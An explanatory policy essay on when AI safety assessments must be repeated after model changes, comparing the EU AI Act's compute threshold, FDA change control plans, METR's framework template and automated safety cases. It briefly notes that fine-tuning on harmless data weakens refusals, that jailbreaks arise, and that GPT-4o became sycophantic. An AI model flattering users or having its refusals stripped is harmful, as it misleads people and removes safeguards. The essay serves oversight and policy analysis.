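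| Original model | Threshold in operations | Threshold divided by the fine-tuning run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known to have 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 500,000 |
| Compute unknown, with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Nearly 800,000 |
| Compute unknown, without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | Nearly 8,000 |

The fine-tuning run falls far below all three thresholds, and much smaller runs can weaken a model's refusals. Guo and colleagues did this by training a model with 8 billion weights on 100 harmless examples. If each example was 500 tokens long, five passes through the data took about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, roughly 1/350 of the run in the table. A test based on compute therefore misses changes that matter a great deal for safety.

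### Why the Commission set the threshold so high

Many European businesses adapt existing models, and the European Commission did not want small modifications to burden them unduly, according to a spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers should become providers only in exceptional cases. Even then, they must document only their own changes to the model.

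The guidelines use a relative threshold because the computing power needed to train on a given amount of data grows with the size of the model, so a fixed threshold would be much easier to cross with a large model than with a small one. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may cross the threshold today. It expects the number to grow as companies use more computing power on modifications, and says it may change its approach.

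The compute test is only an indication, so a small training run that greatly affects systemic risk could in principle still make someone a provider. The FAQ reads more like a fixed rule, because it describes the exceptional cases as those above one third. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change systemic risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, as OpenAI tried to do by fine-tuning gpt-oss before its release. But that duty covers only large-scale harms from the most advanced models. If a travel company's booking assistant starts answering harmful requests after fine-tuning, neither test would require a new assessment, because the assistant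 is probably not a high-risk system and the fine-tuning probably used less compute than the threshold.

Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that modifies a model may be liable for harm the model causes under EU product liability law or general tort law, even if the company isn't a provider under the AI Act. That risk gives the company a reason to test the assistant anyway.

One proposal would add a second trigger to the compute test, called consequence scanning. Before using a modified model, a company would consider what could go wrong, and if it found major risks, it would become a provider regardless of the computing power used. This would also cover changes that involve no training, such as letting a model retrieve documents. A model connected to an ordinary company archive would usually pass, but one connected to a nuclear regulator's files would not.

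The weakness is that someone has to recognise the risk in advance. Hacker and Holweg expect fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data to raise few concerns, but training on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. A company that fine-tuned a model on ordinary conversations between patients and doctors might check them for bias and bad advice, find none, and never learn that the model now refused fewer harmful requests. Hacker and Holweg recommend testing the model before and after fine-tuning, which would reveal the drop and also helps show whether a fault came from the original developer or the customer.

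### Updates by the original developer

The one-third test applies only when another company modifies the model. If the original developer keeps training it, the European Commission treats every later version as the same model, as long as they all come from the same large initial training run. OpenAI could therefore release several updates like those to GPT-4o without legally creating a new model.

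For models with systemic risk, developers must instead assess and reduce the risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Under the Code, they evaluate a model throughout its life and keep checking whether their safeguards work. Continuous assessment fits what is known about updates better than a compute threshold does, but developers have to decide how thorough each check should be.

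The guidelines do include one judgement that lapses when its basis changes. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is among the most advanced, but a developer can try to persuade the Commission otherwise. If it succeeds, it must notify the Commission again when any fact behind the decision changes substantially. The Commission accepts evidence that the model lacks the relevant capabilities, which is a kind of inability argument. It does not accept safeguards as a reason to remove the model from this category, because the underlying risk remains and the developer must keep managing it.

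### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make and how it will test them. After approval, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

For example, a plan might let a maker retrain a program that looks for tumours every three months, using new images from the same type of scanner, as long as the program still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed test. Adapting the program to another type of scanner would fall outside the plan. Unlike the EU's compute test, such a plan depends on what changes and how well the new version works, so it could catch a small but harmful change.

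The AI Act allows something similar for high-risk systems, because a change that the original assessment covered isn't a substantial modification. But Schnurr shows how an approved change can disrupt other systems. In one example, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to monitor patients afterwards. The monitoring system sounds the alarm earlier for patients with a high risk score. The maker of the risk system then updates it under an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients.

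Suppose the monitoring system treats any score above 10% as high risk, and the update lowers a patient's score from 12% to 9%. The alarm will now sound later, although neither the patient nor the monitoring system has changed. The new score may well be more accurate, but the monitoring system's maker chose the 10% limit to suit the old scores. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification when judged on its own, so the hospital would have to test the two together to find the problem.

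Such a plan is harder to write for a general-purpose chatbot, because its developer can't list everything people will use it for. The developer could still get approval for a narrow plan, such as updating the model's knowledge every month if it passes fixed tests of refusals, honesty and privacy. That plan would have done little to prevent the trouble with GPT-4o if its tests had left out sycophancy. It also couldn't cover changes that attackers make.

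### How METR's template handles similar models

Developers of the most advanced models also write their own safety frameworks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for one, based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice and partly on common elements of companies' existing policies. METR offers it as an example, not as its ideal framework.

Under the template, the developer runs quick tests during development each time the effective computing power doubles, after each phase of later training, and before giving the model new tools. It runs a full assessment before release and again whenever the model's capabilities, behaviour, configuration or access to tools change materially. It also repeats the full assessment if the assumptions behind the original judgement change, so a new jailbreak could require one even if the model stayed the same.

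A developer can skip much of this work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison covers one type of risk at a time, and the new model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer finds no materially different way for it to cause that harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of relevant capabilities, apart from negligible differences.
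- The developer knows of no other difference that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

The reference model normally needs a full assessment of its own. This should prevent a long chain in which each model is compared only with a slightly riskier predecessor. The template makes an exception for models on the market before 10 July 2025. These can serve as references without a full assessment under the Code if the developer knows them well and has no reason to think they pose an unacceptable risk.

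The quick tests measure what a model can do, so they wouldn't reveal that a model with the same abilities had stopped refusing. That change would come under the third condition, which depends on what the developer knows. A developer that hadn't tested refusals could honestly say it knew of no difference.

If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete a full assessment of every model that relied on it. That is much longer than the three days before Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5. However, the template separately requires developers to restrict or withdraw a model if they find its risk unacceptable.

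In a November 2025 version, METR added a regular check. The developer repeats the full assessment of its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the check if a more capable model will come out within a month, if the model is similarly safe to a reference model for every identified risk, or if the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed since the last report to the AI Office. The last exception could excuse a model that hasn't changed but whose attackers have improved. The developer would then have to notice without a regular check that its assumptions no longer held, though regular checks are good at catching this kind of change.

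The table compares the EU tests with METR's template for four kinds of change.

| Change | EU test for high-risk systems | EU one-third test | METR's template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A customer fine-tunes the model on a small dataset | New assessment if the change is unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | Not triggered | No specific trigger |
| The original developer retrains its model | Same test as for a customer | Does not apply | Quick tests, and a full assessment if the change is material |
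| The developer gives the model new tools | Same test as for a customer | Not triggered | Quick tests, and a full assessment if the change is material |
| Attackers find a new jailbreak | Not triggered, because nobody modified the system | Not triggered | Full assessment if it materially changes the assumptions |

### Safety cases that update themselves

Another approach is to update the safety case automatically with every change. Zhao argues that people can't keep rewriting a long document when a company releases new versions weekly or even daily. In Zhao's design, software repeats the relevant tests when a component changes, recalculates the results for the whole system, and blocks the release if any result falls below a set limit.

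For example, a company might require that its assistant resist at least 95% of jailbreak attempts and find the right document at least 90% of the time. If a new version of the search tool meant that the assistant found the right document only 88% of the time, the software would stop the release without waiting for a human reviewer.

The software needs rules for combining results. If two image classifiers vote on each answer and score 0.8 and 0.6 for robustness, a cautious rule gives the pair a score of 0.6. Some claims also change between components. A model trained on a dataset that contains personal data may reveal some of it only occasionally, so the software replaces the yes-or-no claim about the dataset with a measured probability that the model will reveal personal data.

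Taking the lowest score works only if combining components creates no new danger. Combining a mailbox, a file store and a web browser does create new danger, so the developer still has to test the whole system. A new jailbreak also doesn't change the developer's software, so the old score would remain until someone added the jailbreak to the tests and reran them.

Automatic tests can be cheap. AISI's attack on the Zero Energy network cost a median of $168 per run, so 12 runs for every weekly release would cost about $105,000 a year. That is a small sum for a leading AI company, although a full set of tests would cost more.

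Human review is much harder to repeat. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took roughly 78 working days over three months. Repeating it for every weekly release would take about 4,000 working days a year, or about 18 full-time reviewers. By the time each review finished, the developer would have released about 12 newer versions. A developer can therefore automate the tests but has to save outside review for larger changes, and needs a way to tell which changes are large enough.

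### Slower fixes and self-chosen triggers

Frequent re-testing can delay urgent repairs. Suppose a jailbreak lets 500 harmful requests through every day. If the developer has a fix but must test it for two weeks before release, another 7,000 harmful requests will succeed during the test. A strict re-testing rule could therefore do more harm than releasing the fix untested.

A developer can avoid most of this delay by treating emergency fixes differently. Going back to an earlier version that passed its tests needs little new testing, as long as the reasons for trusting that version still hold. A stricter classifier is also fairly safe to release at once because it can't give the model new abilities. It may still block requests from people who need help, so the developer should test it soon afterwards. Retraining the model is riskier because it can weaken other safeguards.

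The other objection is that vague triggers leave the decision to the developer. Words such as "substantial", "significant" and "material" can cover cases nobody anticipated, but a company with a launch date has a reason to interpret them narrowly. Outsiders can't easily check its interpretation, especially when, as the audit of 13 AI providers found, they can't link a published evaluation to the system in use.

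Precise triggers are easier to enforce, but they have to measure the right thing. The one-third test is precise but misses almost all fine-tuning. A fall in the measured refusal rate would be a more relevant trigger, though chance also affects that rate. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and the developer tests each new version on a new random set of 440 such requests. The table shows what happens if a fall of 2 or 4 percentage points triggers a full assessment.

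| Fall that triggers an assessment | Unchanged versions that trigger it by chance | Versions with a true fall of 3 points that escape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | About 9% | About 25% |
| 4 points | About 0.3% | About 73% |

A developer that releases 100 versions a year would have about nine false alarms with the lower trigger and usually none with the higher one, but the higher trigger would miss most real 3-point drops. A larger test reduces both kinds of error and, if it is automated, enlarging it may cost much less than an unnecessary outside review.

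Precise and vague triggers can also work together. Any change to the weights, instructions, tools or filters could trigger automatic tests, and a clear fall in the results could trigger a full assessment. Staff or outside experts could request one when the test results were good but something seemed wrong, as OpenAI's testers felt about GPT-4o. The developer would still choose the tests and the limits, so a regulator would need to see them in advance and check the results. Otherwise, a developer whose model failed could raise the limit and release it anyway.
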